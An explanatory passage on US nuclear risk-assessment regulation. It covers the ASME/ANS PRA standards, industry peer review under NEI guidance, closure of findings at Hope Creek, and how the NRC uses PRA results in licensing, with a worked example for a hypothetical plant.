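| 2024 | The current edition makes minor corrections and expands two human reliability requirements |

The 2022 edition was the first thorough rewrite since the merger. It has many more supporting requirements than before, although the committee also deleted some. The committee clarified the parts on high winds and external floods, drawing on the additional PRAs that analysts had completed for those hazards. It gathered the scattered rules on screening and peer review into Part 1 and added requirements for judging newly developed methods. It also withdrew the part on seismic margin assessment, which estimates how strong an earthquake a plant can withstand.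 The NRC had already said that this technique could not replace a seismic PRA, because it does not identify accident sequences and estimate their frequency.

The committee also removed Category III throughout. It argued that Category II already calls for refined, realistic analysis of whatever matters most to risk, and that going further was welcome but "not something that needs to be codified" in a set of minimum requirements.

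Other scopes have their own standards. The societies issued one for Level 2 in June 2024, after a trial version in 2014. Their standards for shutdown (2014) and Level 3 (2017) were also trial versions, which let analysts test the requirements on real plants before a final edition. ANS's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) applies to reactors that use a coolant other than light water, and covers everything from the initiating event to the harm outside the plant. It does not use CDF or LERF, because many of these designs have nothing equivalent to core damage in a light-water reactor.

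### The edition the NRC endorses

The NRC has not kept up with these changes. Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, issued in December 2020, endorses the 2009 edition with some exceptions, along with the 2017 alternative for earthquakes. It does not endorse the 2013 addendum, and it predates the 2022 and 2024 editions. It was still the latest version on the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, in May 2026, and the NRC does not appear to have issued another by early October.

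The NRC expects the next technical revision to endorse the 2022 edition, as well as the standards for Level 2, shutdown and advanced light-water reactors once those are ready. It has endorsed the 2021 standard for other reactors only provisionally, in a separate trial guide that it reissued in August 2026 with minimal changes.

The text that the NRC endorses for operating plants still has a Category III, which the societies abolished four years ago. This makes little practical difference, since the NRC asks for Category II in most cases. The delay matters more for the requirements that the committee added or clarified in 2022, which licensees can follow although the endorsed text does not contain them. Endorsement also has legal consequences for some newer reactors. Federal rules require holders of a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, to upgrade their PRAs every four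 years to cover the initiating events and operating modes in NRC-endorsed standards.

### What the standards leave out

Some gaps come from dividing the work among several documents. The main standard covers a reactor at power, so accidents during refuelling need another standard. According to its publisher, ANS (2024), the Level 2 standard covers only fuel inside the reactor vessel of a single unit. It excludes spent fuel pools and accidents that spread across several reactors, as happened at Fukushima in 2011. The standard for advanced reactors covers releases from more than one reactor, but it excludes harm to on-site workers, as well as fires during shutdown, because analysts had too little experience with such fires.

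Screening creates gaps within the scope of a PRA. Under the NRC's criteria, analysts can drop a hazard if a demonstrably pessimistic calculation puts its CDF below 1 in a million per year. They can also drop it if the level of the hazard that the plant was designed to withstand is expected less than once in 100,000 years and would then cause core damage less than one time in ten. The product of those two limits is also 1 in a million per year. Ten hazards just under the limit could add up to more than the small plant's whole CDF from internal events, which is 9 in a million per year. The true total would be lower, since the calculations are pessimistic. For new designs with a CDF below 1 in a million per year, the NRC says analysts should adjust the threshold.

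All three standards exclude deliberate attack. The 2021 standard for advanced reactors, which has the widest scope, excludes releases caused by "purposeful human-induced security threats", such as sabotage and terrorism. Deliberate attack is the only hazard that the main standard explicitly excludes.

The exclusion fits the way a PRA works. In the small plant, the probability of losing both diesels and the steam pump after a power failure is 0.0043 × 0.05, or about 1 in 5,000, assuming the equipment fails by chance. A saboteur who knew the plant would disable all three together, and the probability would depend on skill and access instead of failure rates. The analyst would also need to know how often someone will try, which cannot be estimated from maintenance records. Attackers respond to defences, so an estimate might stop being valid as soon as the plant acted on it.

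A licensee's CDF therefore estimates only accident risk. If a change to the plant made sabotage easier without affecting accident risk, the PRA would not show it. The NRC regulates protection against attack under separate security rules.

### Whether consensus sets the bar too low

The nuclear industry helps write the ASME/ANS standard, so the standard may require little more than plants already do, and several of its features suggest this. The NRC reports that the societies deliberately based it on current good practice, which is defined partly by what plants already do. Most base PRAs omit pipe failures because omitting them is normal. The advanced reactor standard omits fires during shutdown because few people had modelled them. In 2022 the committee abolished the only grade above current practice.

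The committee's make-up adds to the concern. For the 2024 edition, the two co-chairs and two vice co-chairs came from Energy Harbor and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran nuclear plants, and from GE Hitachi and Westinghouse, which design them. ASME replies that it used accredited procedures, which call for a balance of interests on the committee and a public comment period open to regulators and academics. This balance stops one company from dictating the text, but it does less to correct a view that most experts share, because nearly all of them have worked for the industry or its regulator.

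The committee's defence of minimum requirements is stronger. Every licensee has to be able to meet a minimum, and Category II already concentrates effort where the risk is. Going much beyond current practice would also make peer review difficult, because the NRC wants reviewers to have done the kind of analysis they are reviewing, and few people would be qualified to review a technique that has hardly been used. The NRC can also take exception to a requirement in the consensus standard, or ask for more than Category II when a request calls for it, as with pipe failures.

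The last part of the reply is that the standard follows practice as practice improves. The societies' principles call it a living document that should not hold back research, and the section on newly developed methods gives analysts a way to use techniques that are not yet common. But the record on updating is poor. Nine years passed between the 2013 addendum and the 2022 rewrite, and in 2026 the NRC was still endorsing the 2009 text. A standard based on current practice goes out of date unless it is revised, and the version that applies to most licensees is 17 years old.

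## How an industry peer review is done

The NRC wants someone other than a PRA's builders to have checked a licensee's claim that the model meets the ASME/ANS standard. A peer review team of PRA specialists grades the model against the standard and lists its defects. The nuclear industry organises these reviews itself, under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its policy organisation, and the NRC uses the results when it judges a licensee's request.

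### From NEI 00-02 to NEI 17-07

Peer review of plant PRAs is older than the standard. NEI's first guide, NEI 00-02, came out in 2000, when the engineering societies were still drafting the standard, so the early teams graded models against the industry's own criteria. NEI later compared those criteria with the published standard and found that they did not cover all its requirements, according to *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program* (Tschiltz, 2005), an NRC memorandum. NEI had licensees assess their own models against the missing requirements rather than calling for new reviews, and its *Industry PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2006) added a procedure for this to the original guide.

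NEI then issued separate guides for other kinds of review. *Process for Performing Follow-on PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME PRA Standard* (2005) covered repeat reviews, *Fire PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2007) covered fire models, and NEI (2012) covered external hazards such as earthquakes. In August 2019 NEI combined them into one guide, NEI 17-07, which the NRC endorsed in full the next year.

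Anderson (2018), in *Execution of the subset of issues from the standard important to TSTF-505*, sent the NRC a late draft of NEI 17-07. The staff's comments, still in the margins, show where the industry and the regulator disagreed. NEI revised the guide again before issuing it. Anderson (2019), in *reminder.. NEI-17-07 and revision to PWROG document on review requirements\definitions*, told the NRC that NEI had not adopted a few of the staff's comments as written.

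### Who commissions the review and who sits on the team

The licensee starts the process by deciding whether the review will cover a whole hazard group or only a few technical elements. It then asks an independent vendor or an owners' group (an association of licensees with the same make of reactor) to organise the review. Before the review begins, the licensee should grade its own model on every supporting requirement and note which documents contain the evidence. The reviewers start from this self-assessment but can ask for any other document.

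In the margin of the 2018 draft, an NRC commenter praised NEI's description of the self-assessment but added that the few self-assessments the staff had seen gave only the licensee's own grades. *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022 with Focus on Fire PRA* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) counts 169 supporting requirements for fire models alone in the edition before the 2022 rewrite. A reviewer who has only the licensee's grade and a few minutes for each requirement will find it hard to disagree with the grade.

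NEI recommends five to eight reviewers for a full-scope review. The leader should have at least ten years' experience in nuclear PRA. The other members should have at least five years' experience in nuclear plants or nuclear PRA, and each should have helped build, or technically managed, at least one PRA of the type under review. NEI also wants them to have taken part in an earlier peer review, but the licensee can waive this for someone with similar experience, such as defending their own plant's PRA before a review team.

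The licensee sees the reviewers' résumés and approves every team member. The team should include more than one person with experience in each key aspect of the model, although the standard lets a single expert review a technical element. Under the draft, a trainee observer could become a full member partway through if the leader and the licensee agreed. NRC staff wanted NEI to drop this option. They commented that the few times someone had questioned a reviewer's qualifications, the résumé had changed afterwards. An NRC working-group paper notes that doubts about reviewers have sometimes come up only after the review, which causes trouble for both the agency and the licensee.

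### The week at the plant

Each reviewer spends about a week reading before the visit, which lasts a week. The licensee's analysts first present the model. The reviewers then split into small groups to check every technical element broadly and examine parts of each in more depth.

Reviewers also walk through the plant to compare it with the model, particularly for fires, floods and earthquakes. For a fire model, they may first look at how the analysts divided the plant into areas and where the fire suppression equipment is, then visit the places where specific fires could start, and sometimes return to settle open questions. For an earthquake model, they check the estimates of how well equipment would survive shaking. At the small plant from the first section, reviewers could find on such a walk that both diesels draw fuel from one tank.

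The team can also ask the licensee to rerun the model with a different assumption. For example, a reviewer might doubt that one diesel could carry the small plant's load. Rerunning the model with both diesels required would raise the CDF about twentyfold, so the reviewers would know to spend more of their week on the load calculation than on the diesel's failure rate. They also examine the licensee's procedure for keeping the model up to date.

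NEI and the NRC disagreed about how much of the model a team has to look at. NEI's draft described peer review as a sampling process, but NRC staff insisted that the team review every supporting requirement. Anderson replied that one disputed sentence was a direct quotation from the standard, which NEI could not edit. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the draft has a full-scope team review each requirement or record why it does not apply, but lets the team open the files on only a few systems when a requirement covers 40. The NRC's clarifications to the standard also require the report to list the supporting requirements the team reviewed.

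### Grades, findings and suggestions

Two or three reviewers propose a capability category for each supporting requirement, then the whole team discusses it and tries to agree. Anyone who still disagrees can put a dissenting opinion in the report. One NEI draft called for a leader who could "drive consensus". An NRC commenter thought this sounded like bullying, and NEI changed the verb to "achieve".

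The team writes up specific problems as facts and observations, which it classifies as findings or suggestions. A finding is a defect that the licensee has to fix or show to be harmless. Deficiencies that keep a requirement below Category II generally become findings. A suggestion is an improvement that the reviewers would like but does not affect whether the model is good enough. The reviewers decide by consensus which problems are findings.

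On the last day the team presents its preliminary results to the licensee's managers. After that, the team can pursue only the questions it has already raised. The licensee comments on a draft report, then the team finishes it and every member signs it. The final report is generally the licensee's confidential property, so outsiders rarely learn how many findings a review produced.

A 2010 review of the fire PRA for Hope Creek, a boiling water reactor in New Jersey, produced 76 facts and observations. Rosenberg (2018) reported the count in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report on Observations of Implementation of an Industry*, after NRC staff observed follow-up work on the PRA. One fire model cannot establish what is typical, but 76 is a lot for a model that the licensee was supposed to have checked itself first.

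### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose a team reviews the small plant's internal events model. The details are again invented. On the second day, the reviewer assigned to data looks up the source of the 0.05 failure probability for a diesel generator. Neither the source nor the fault tree counts failures of the output breaker, the switch that connects the generator to the plant's wiring.

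The reviewer then checks five more components and finds that the analysts did not define a boundary for any of them. The omission is systematic, so the team grades the requirement on component boundaries as not met and writes a finding. If the analysts had included the breaker but forgotten to cite the source for its failure rate, the team would probably have written a suggestion instead.

The licensee defines a boundary for every component and adds a breaker with a failure probability of 0.01 to each diesel's fault tree. Each diesel now fails to deliver power about 6% of the time. If 4% of those failures are still shared, the core damage frequency rises from 9 in a million to about 11 in a million. The longer diesel repair the licensee requested now adds 3.3 in a million to the year's risk instead of 2.8.

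The licensee could describe the repair in its next request to the NRC, but licensees often did this badly. An NRC paper lists descriptions that left out part of the defect, failed to address its full extent, or recorded only that the licensee disagreed with the reviewers. The agency had also accepted new peer reviews as a way to clear old findings, but a new review is a lot of work for a defect as small as a missing breaker.

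In 2017 NEI proposed a cheaper way to close findings, and the NRC accepted it with conditions. An independent assessment team reads each finding and the licensee's repair, then decides whether the model now meets the requirement it had failed. At the small plant, two reviewers would check the new fault trees and the data notes, confirm that the model meets the requirement at Category II, and ask the rest of the team to agree. The licensee could then leave the finding out of future requests. If it later changed the document that justified the closure, the finding would reopen.

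### What happened at Hope Creek

In September 2018, two NRC observers watched an independent assessment team spend a week on the 76 items. The team's preliminary results were:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 18 |
| Replaced by a new peer review of the changed part of the model | 33 |
| Partly resolved, or resolved apart from the paperwork | 9 |
| Still open | 16 |

Eight years after the original review, a third of the items still needed work, although the team gave the licensee about four more weeks to resolve outstanding issues. The reviewers met at a contractor's office in Pennsylvania and used detailed photographs and maps instead of walking through the plant, which the NRC observers considered adequate for the findings in question. The observers also noticed that the team had sometimes overlooked the NRC's clarifications to the standard, and the team then took those clarifications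 into account.

NRC staff also saw teams close findings using the older standards that the original reviewers had applied, instead of the 2009 edition. *Summary of July 19, 2019, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute* (Miller, 2019) records that the industry thought its guidance allowed this and considered it the most workable approach. The staff replied that a licensee relying on pre-2009 standards would have to provide extra justification in its requests. A closed finding may therefore mean only that the model meets an older version of the requirement.

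### Maintenance or upgrade

According to the NRC, an independent assessment team cannot close a finding that the licensee resolved by upgrading the model. The finding stays open until a new peer review, usually a focused-scope review, which covers only the affected requirements. An upgrade introduces a method or a scope that reviewers have not examined. Maintenance, such as adding fault trees for a newly installed pump or updating failure data, keeps the model in step with the plant using methods they have already examined.

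The breaker change in the small plant's model counts as maintenance because the analysts used the same kind of fault tree and data as before. But suppose reviewers had objected to a rough estimate of how often the crew fails to take over the steam pump by hand, and the licensee had replaced it with an estimate from a detailed human reliability method that it had never used. That would be an upgrade even if the new probability were almost the same, because no outsider would have checked whether the analysts understood the method.

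At Hope Creek, the licensee had changed its human reliability analysis, fire modelling and treatment of fires that force operators to leave the control room. The same six people did both the focused-scope review and the closure review, and they struggled to finish in the time available. The focused-scope review also produced new findings, which that team could not close.

Other changes are harder to classify. A rare cause of accidents may share an event tree with similar causes in the internal events model but have its own in the fire model. NEI's draft guide says this might not be an upgrade, because the method is the same, but still calls for a review because the model has changed significantly.

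The licensee first decides whether a change to its model is maintenance or an upgrade, and it can avoid a peer review by choosing maintenance. During a closure review, the team checks the licensee's reasoning. At other times, the main check is the licensee's own procedure, which the original peer reviewers examined once. The NRC's staff have recommended that future work concentrate on independently verifying how licensees maintain and upgrade their models. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an owners' group procedure for distinguishing maintenance from upgrades, which gives the staff a common test.

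### Newly developed methods

A peer review is mainly a comparison with good practice, so it works less well for a method that nobody has used before. NEI's 2018 draft would have let the plant's own review team examine such a method. The team would ask whether the method's developers had stated its limits, justified their assumptions, used relevant data and explained why its results differed from those of similar methods. The draft excluded anyone who had developed the method or whose immediate supervisor had, and it required at least two reviewers.

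NRC staff objected to letting review teams accept new methods, as the industry wanted. They thought a team could comment on a new method but should always record it as a problem so that the agency would see it. The draft already stated that a team's acceptance was not regulatory approval.

NEI and the NRC also defined a "new" method differently. NEI's draft counted a method as new only until a formal peer review had evaluated it, but the NRC's guidance on closing findings counted it as new until the agency's own staff had reviewed it.

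The industry and the NRC eventually separated the review of a new method from the review of its use at a particular plant. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an owners' group's requirements for reviewing new methods, two years before the standard gained its own. NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), a parallel guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, makes the same division. Reviewers judge the method against the requirements for new methods, and when a licensee adopts it, reviewers check its use in the licensee's model against the ordinary standard. A method that passed its own review can therefore still fail at a plant whose engineers misapplied it.

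### Whether the reviewers are independent enough

Peer reviewers work for other licensees, reactor vendors and consulting firms. The experience requirements make this almost unavoidable, since most people who have worked on the same type of PRA are employed in the industry. A reviewer may have to defend a model the next year before a team that includes one of the analysts they reviewed, which gives both a reason to be lenient. The licensee's right to approve every reviewer adds to the concern about leniency.

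The conflict rules in the 2018 draft are loose. They firmly exclude only people who worked on the PRA under review, and even then the licensee can accept someone who worked on a different part of the model, as long as the report mentions it. Reviewers can come from another plant owned by the same company, or from a contractor that currently does other work for the licensee. NEI argues that complete independence is hard to combine with enough expertise. That is probably true, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and it is a reason to want outside checks on the reviewers.

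The Hope Creek review shows how small the pool of specialists is. Most of the independent assessment team and most of the licensee's representatives worked for the same consulting firm, Jensen Hughes. The licensee told the NRC it had made sure that no reviewer had previously worked on its PRA. The team left 16 items open and 9 only partly resolved, which is hard to explain if its members were favouring colleagues. However, NRC observers were present, and reviewers may be stricter when the regulator is watching.

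The NRC tested the industry's assessments more directly in 2004 and 2005. Its staff and contractors spent a week at each of five plants and graded the internal events model on every supporting requirement before looking at the industry's grades. Tschiltz reports that the grades generally agreed, and the branch that ran the trial concluded that peer review was an effective and efficient way to find weaknesses. But at four of the plants the staff compared their grades with the licensee's self-assessment. They compared them directly with a peer review against the standard only at San Onofre. The trial is therefore better evidence about the industry's grading in general than about peer reviewers.

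The memorandum also lists more than 30 supporting requirements that most of the plants failed or that the assessors had graded inconsistently. One concerns accidents that affect several reactors on a site at once, such as a loss of outside power. At three sites the NRC staff could not tell whether or how the model covered these accidents, although the peer review or self-assessment had marked the requirement as met. Peer reviewers had also read a requirement to document expert judgement too narrowly, as covering only formal expert panels, and most had marked it as not applicable. The staff may have been wrong in some of these disagreements, since they had only a week and often worked from incomplete documentation.

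If these were errors by the industry's assessors, favouritism probably does not explain them, because the same misreadings appeared at several plants. More likely, analysts and reviewers had learned to read the requirements in the same way. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot prevent that, because a reviewer with no ties to the licensee but the same training as its analysts would probably pass the same model.

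Comparing results across many reviews is one way to catch shared errors, and NEI's draft listed this among the aims of peer review. NRC staff commented that none of the industry's guidance explained how to do this, and told NEI to delete the aim. In a separate comment on the draft, one person suggested that if reviews were still striving for consistency after almost 20 years, the industry was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong". NEI kept the aim in its 2020 guide for other reactor types. Without such comparisons, a misreading common to most review teams is likely to last until NRC staff examine a model themselves.

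## How the NRC accepts a model for a licensing decision

Peer reviewers report to the licensee, so the NRC still has to decide whether a model can support a particular request. It has set out in advance what would persuade it that a base PRA is sound, so that its staff can check the few places where a request could go wrong instead of reading the whole model each time. In the pilot reviews of 2004 and 2005, the internal events model alone took a team a week at each plant.

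### What Regulatory Guide 1.200 asks for

Regulatory Guide 1.200 combines a staff position, the ASME/ANS standard, and peer review. The staff position describes the scope, technical elements, and level of detail of an acceptable PRA, and how closely it must match the plant as built and operated. The standard turns these expectations into requirements that can be checked one by one, and the peer review provides evidence that a particular model meets them. The NRC treats the three as dependent on one another. It needs the peer review because a claim to meet the standard would otherwise rest only on the licensee's word, and it needs its own position to judge a standard that the industry helped to write.

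A licensee that follows the guide gets a shorter review. Since 2004 the NRC has promised that its reviewers will not need to examine the base PRA in depth. They can concentrate on key assumptions and any problems from the peer review that affect the request. The staff may still look deeper when the request or method is novel, the circumstances are unusual, or the plant is so new that parts of the guide don't fit it.

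The NRC endorses the standard with exceptions and clarifications, which the staff write after comparing each requirement with their own position. A licensee that relies on the guide has to follow the standard with those changes. For example, the NRC still endorses the 2009 edition, but in 2020 it replaced some of that edition's definitions, including those of PRA maintenance and PRA upgrade, with ones from the owners' group for pressurized water reactors. The staff also clarified that a peer review report has to list the supporting requirements the team reviewed, so that readers can tell a requirement the team passed from one it skipped.

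### From trial use to Revision 3

The NRC published a draft of the guide in November 2002, seven months after ASME issued its first standard. Public comments were positive, but the staff thought the best way to settle the remaining technical issues was to try the guide on real requests. They therefore issued the first version, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004), for trial use only. It did not establish a final staff position, so they could revise it without justifying the change under the Backfit Rule, which limits the NRC's power to impose new demands on existing plants.

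Tschiltz reported a pilot of the guide at five plants, where each plant's PRA supported a real request for a licence change. The branch that ran the pilot concluded that the guide needed no specific changes, but it wanted the staff's review instructions to explain when a reviewer should audit a licensee's documents. It also asked for more guidance on identifying key assumptions.

| Version | Date | Main change |
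|---|---|---|
| Trial use | February 2004 | Endorses ASME's first standard, for internal events at power |
| Revision 1 | January 2007 | First version for general use |
| Revision 2 | March 2009 | Endorses the combined ASME/ANS standard, which adds fires, earthquakes and other hazards |
| Revision 3 | December 2020 | Endorses a single peer review guide, requirements for new methods and the alternative requirements for earthquakes |

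Revision 2 of the guide, the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009), remained current for almost twelve years. During that time many licensees built fire probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) to support new fire protection programmes, and some used new methods. The 2009 PRA standard doesn't define new methods or set requirements for reviewing them. Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020), in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3*, a staff briefing to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said this gap had made the fire reviews inefficient and had made the staff lose confidence that peer reviewers could judge new methods.

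Revision 3 filled the gap using the owners' group's 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements for newly developed methods. The staff also put more weight on closing peer review findings about a new method before any licensee uses it. Previously, a licensee might only have explained why a finding did not matter. NEI and the owners' group sent 18 of the 19 public comments on the draft, and one person sent the other, so almost nobody outside the industry commented.

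In 2020 the staff expected Revision 4 to endorse newer standards. A preliminary version, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), had the narrower purpose of updating the guide for a proposed rule. The rule would require a PRA from applicants who use the older two-step process of getting a construction permit and then an operating licence. The staff marked the draft as not an official position, and the NRC listed it among the guidance to accompany the rule. Revision 4 is not on the NRC's list of guides.

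In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing regulations, and its chairman hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of the year, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in the trade magazine POWER. The next revision of the guide will probably have to fit that rewrite as well as the 2022 standard.

### The bargain over PRA quality

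The guide solved only part of the NRC's problem, because its trial version endorsed only one PRA standard, which covered internal events at power. Fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown can matter just as much to a request. If the NRC had refused to use PRA results until the engineering societies had finished every standard, it would have stopped a programme the commissioners wanted to expand. If it had kept accepting whatever models licensees had, they would have had little reason to improve them.

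In September 2003 the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, proposed raising in phases the quality expected of risk models. The staff wrote a plan for this, SECY-04-0118, in July 2004, and the commissioners gave their instructions on it that October. The phases differ in how many endorsed standards exist for the accidents that matter to a request.

| Phase | What the staff expect of the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | It is good enough for the particular request. The staff judge this case by case under general guidance. |
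| 2 | It meets an endorsed standard for every hazard that matters to the decision. Each type of request enters this phase when the standards it needs exist. |
| 3 | It meets endorsed standards for all hazards and operating states, so that one base PRA can support every type of request then foreseen. |
| 4 | It is a full, state-of-the-art PRA. The staff's plan left this phase for later. |

Suppose the small plant's licensee had asked in 2005 for more time to repair a diesel generator. Its internal events model could meet the ASME standard, but the NRC staff had not yet endorsed a standard for fire models. If fire mattered to the request, the staff would have reviewed the fire analysis themselves or accepted a deliberately pessimistic estimate. After they endorsed a fire standard in 2009, they could expect the licensee's fire model to meet it.

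Licensees could therefore keep using their existing models, as long as they improved them when new standards arrived. Until those standards arrived, the NRC accepted weaker evidence, and reviewers had to do more of the checking themselves. The staff gave priority to requests whose models met the standards already available. Lochbaum had asked for a pause instead in 2000.

The commissioners wanted Phase 3 by the end of 2008. It is still incomplete for operating plants, because the text that the NRC endorses covers reactors at power but not during shutdown, so the intermediate phase has in practice become permanent. The NRC handles gaps in a model by restricting what a licensee may do with the result or by asking for a pessimistic estimate of whatever the model omits. That approach is defensible for a diesel repair at full power but weaker for a plant-wide programme, where an omitted hazard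 could change which equipment looks important.

### How much added risk the NRC allows

Whether a model is good enough is a separate question from whether its answer is acceptable. The NRC sets out its test for the answer in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff expect every proposed change to satisfy five principles, which they restated in a draft revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2012):

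- The change complies with current regulations, unless the licensee is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The licensee monitors the effects afterwards.

The PRA mainly addresses the fourth. A change that removed the only barrier against some accident could fail on defence in depth even if the PRA put the added risk near zero. The NRC allows only small increases because analysts keep discovering new safety problems, even in an industry this old. Licensees must justify their methods and data, and the NRC expects them to use the PRA to find ways to reduce risk, not only to find requirements to drop.

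Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives numerical limits for the fourth principle. The figures below are frequencies per million reactor-years.

| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers the request, unless the plant's total risk appears unusually high |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers the request if the licensee can reasonably show a total CDF below 100 and a total LERF below 10 |
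| Above 10 | Above 1 | Does not normally consider the request |

The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate, and its reviewers examine a result more closely as it nears one. They also look at the combined effect of earlier changes, because a licensee could otherwise divide one large increase into several small ones.

Suppose the small plant's licensee revises the request described in the first section. It still wants to be allowed 14 days instead of 3 for diesel repairs, but now plans to overhaul each diesel once a year while the reactor is running. Each diesel would be out of service for 2% of the year, or about a week, and never both at once. The calculation uses the original model, from before the licensee added the missing output breakers.

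With one diesel out, the plant's CDF is 100 in a million per year, as before. The plant would spend two weeks, or 4% of the year, in that condition, which contributes 0.04 × 100, or about 4 in a million. Subtracting the plant's normal risk over those two weeks leaves an increase of 3.7 in a million. The total CDF would be about 12 in a million. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, LERF rises by nearly 0.4 in a million, to a little over 1. Both increases fall in the middle band, and both totals are well below the ceilings, so the staff would consider the request.

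Regulatory Guide 1.177, a companion guide for repair times and test intervals, adds a limit on each outage. The extra probability of core damage during the outage should be below 1 in a million, or below 10 in a million if the licensee takes effective precautions. A diesel outage lasting the full 14 days would add about 3.5 in a million, so the licensee has to offer precautions, such as postponing an overhaul when a storm threatens the power lines.

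### One request from start to finish

The licensee sends the NRC a description of the change, an argument that the change meets each of the five principles, and the calculated increases in core damage frequency and large early release frequency. It also summarises the peer reviews of its model. An open finding doesn't block the request as long as the licensee addresses its effect on the results for that request. In 2020 the NRC staff agreed with commenters that a licensee could weigh the cost of formally closing a finding against the benefit.

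Suppose the small plant has one open finding, about its internal flood model. The licensee explains that no large pipe runs near the diesels or the steam pump. The application also lists the model's key assumptions, including one about how long the batteries last.

NRC staff start with an acceptance check, deciding whether the application has enough information for a full review without judging its merits. They can ask for a supplement or send the application back. In the small plant's application, they notice that the peer review team worked to the 2005 edition of the standard. Revision 3 requires the licensee to address the differences between that edition and the 2009 text that the NRC endorses. The licensee supplies the comparison and the review begins. The NRC also publishes a notice so that the public can comment on the request or ask for a hearing.

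In an audit, the reviewers decide which parts of the PRA the request depends on, starting from the licensee's list. For the diesel request, they would look at the loss of outside power, the diesels, the steam pump and the crew's actions during a blackout, and largely ignore pipe breaks. They can then read the supporting files without requiring the licensee to formally submit them all. During the 2004 and 2005 pilot, licensees sent documents to NEI's office in Washington for the staff to read before each site visit. As Tschiltz explains, this saved licensees from putting their PRAs on the NRC's official record. It also kept the material out of public view. If the staff want to rely on something from an audit in their decision, they ask the licensee to submit it in writing.

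Suppose a reviewer opens the file on the steam pump. In a blackout, the pump room loses its ventilation and heats up while the pump runs. The licensee's analysts assumed that the heat would not damage the pump's controls, but they did not list this among the key assumptions. Reviewers found similar omissions at each of the five pilot plants. Accident conditions such as heat or debris might have disabled equipment, and the licensees had typically not recorded why they left these conditions out.

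**Written questions.** The reviewer sends a formal request for additional information, asking for the technical basis of the assumption and its effect on the result. Whether the assumption is key depends on two conditions in the NRC's 2004 guide, which defined a key source of uncertainty as an issue where experts have no agreed approach and the choice of approach is known to affect the PRA's results. A disputed choice that barely changes the results would not qualify, nor would an important input that everyone estimates in the same accepted way.

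Which assumptions are key depends on the request as well as the model. Assumptions about the steam pump matter a lot when one diesel is out for a week, but they would matter little if the licensee wanted to inspect certain pipe welds less often. A licensee therefore can't use one list of key assumptions for every application.

In a sensitivity study, the reviewer asks the licensee to rerun the model on a less favourable assumption. For example, assuming that heat disables the pump in one blackout out of ten raises the pump's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.15.

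| Steam pump's failure probability | CDF with both diesels available | CDF with one diesel out | Added by the overhauls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 in a million | 100 in a million | 3.7 in a million |
| 0.15 | 26 in a million | 300 in a million | 11 in a million |

Without subtracting the ordinary risk of those two weeks, the added amounts would be 4 and 12 in a million. On either calculation, the less favourable assumption puts the request above the usual limit of 10 in a million. The increase in LERF would also exceed its limit of 1 in a million. The request reaches the limit of 10 in a million when the pump's failure probability is about 0.14, so the reviewer only needs to know whether the probability could plausibly be that high.

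The licensee could get back under the limit by cutting each overhaul to six days, which would bring the increase down to 9 in a million. A good reviewer would not be satisfied, because the shorter overhaul leaves unresolved the doubt about the pump, which is the plant's last means of cooling the core in a blackout. The limits are useful here mainly because they show which assumption to investigate.

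Suppose the licensee then calculates the temperature in the pump room. It finds that the controls will survive if the crew opens two doors within an hour but may fail otherwise. It writes this step into the emergency procedure and adds to the model the chance that the crew forgets. The pump's failure probability is now 0.07, and the overhauls add about 5 in a million.

**Decision.** The staff explain in a public safety evaluation why the PRA results are sound enough for this request and how the change satisfies the other principles. If they approve the change, the NRC amends the licence. Whatever the calculated risk, reviewers would also want to know that the small plant's remaining diesel can carry the load alone and that the plant has more than one way to restore power.

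The NRC can attach conditions to the licence amendment. It might require the licensee to train its crews on the new door procedure before the first overhaul, and to keep the steam pump available whenever a diesel is out. The licensee can't drop a condition without the NRC's approval. A commitment made only in a letter is weaker, because the licensee can usually change it under its own procedures.

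The small plant's request went well because a reviewer asked about the pump room, but nothing in the process guaranteed that anyone would. The licensee had not listed the assumption and the peer reviewers had not objected to it, so a reviewer who followed the guide's advice to concentrate on key assumptions and peer review findings would have looked elsewhere. Reviewers who have seen many plants know where to look for such assumptions, and the shorter review relies heavily on that experience. The NRC expanded its advice on key assumptions in Revision 3, but a licensee's list will always be weakest on the choices its analysts made without noticing.

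### Adequate and acceptable

The NRC's current term, PRA acceptability, follows a staff dissent. An NRC employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a differing professional opinion, which starts a formal internal review. The NRC's footnote on the term cites one such case, DPO-2016-001, and distinguishes acceptability from technical adequacy. Technical adequacy means that the analysts did the technical work in line with the standard. Acceptability also covers the model's scope, level of detail and match to the plant, and the staff determine it separately for each request they review.

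The small plant's internal events model could meet every supporting requirement and still be unacceptable for sorting the plant's equipment by importance. A valve that hardly matters in that model might be critical in a fire, so the licensee would need to account for fires in some way before relaxing the requirements on that valve.

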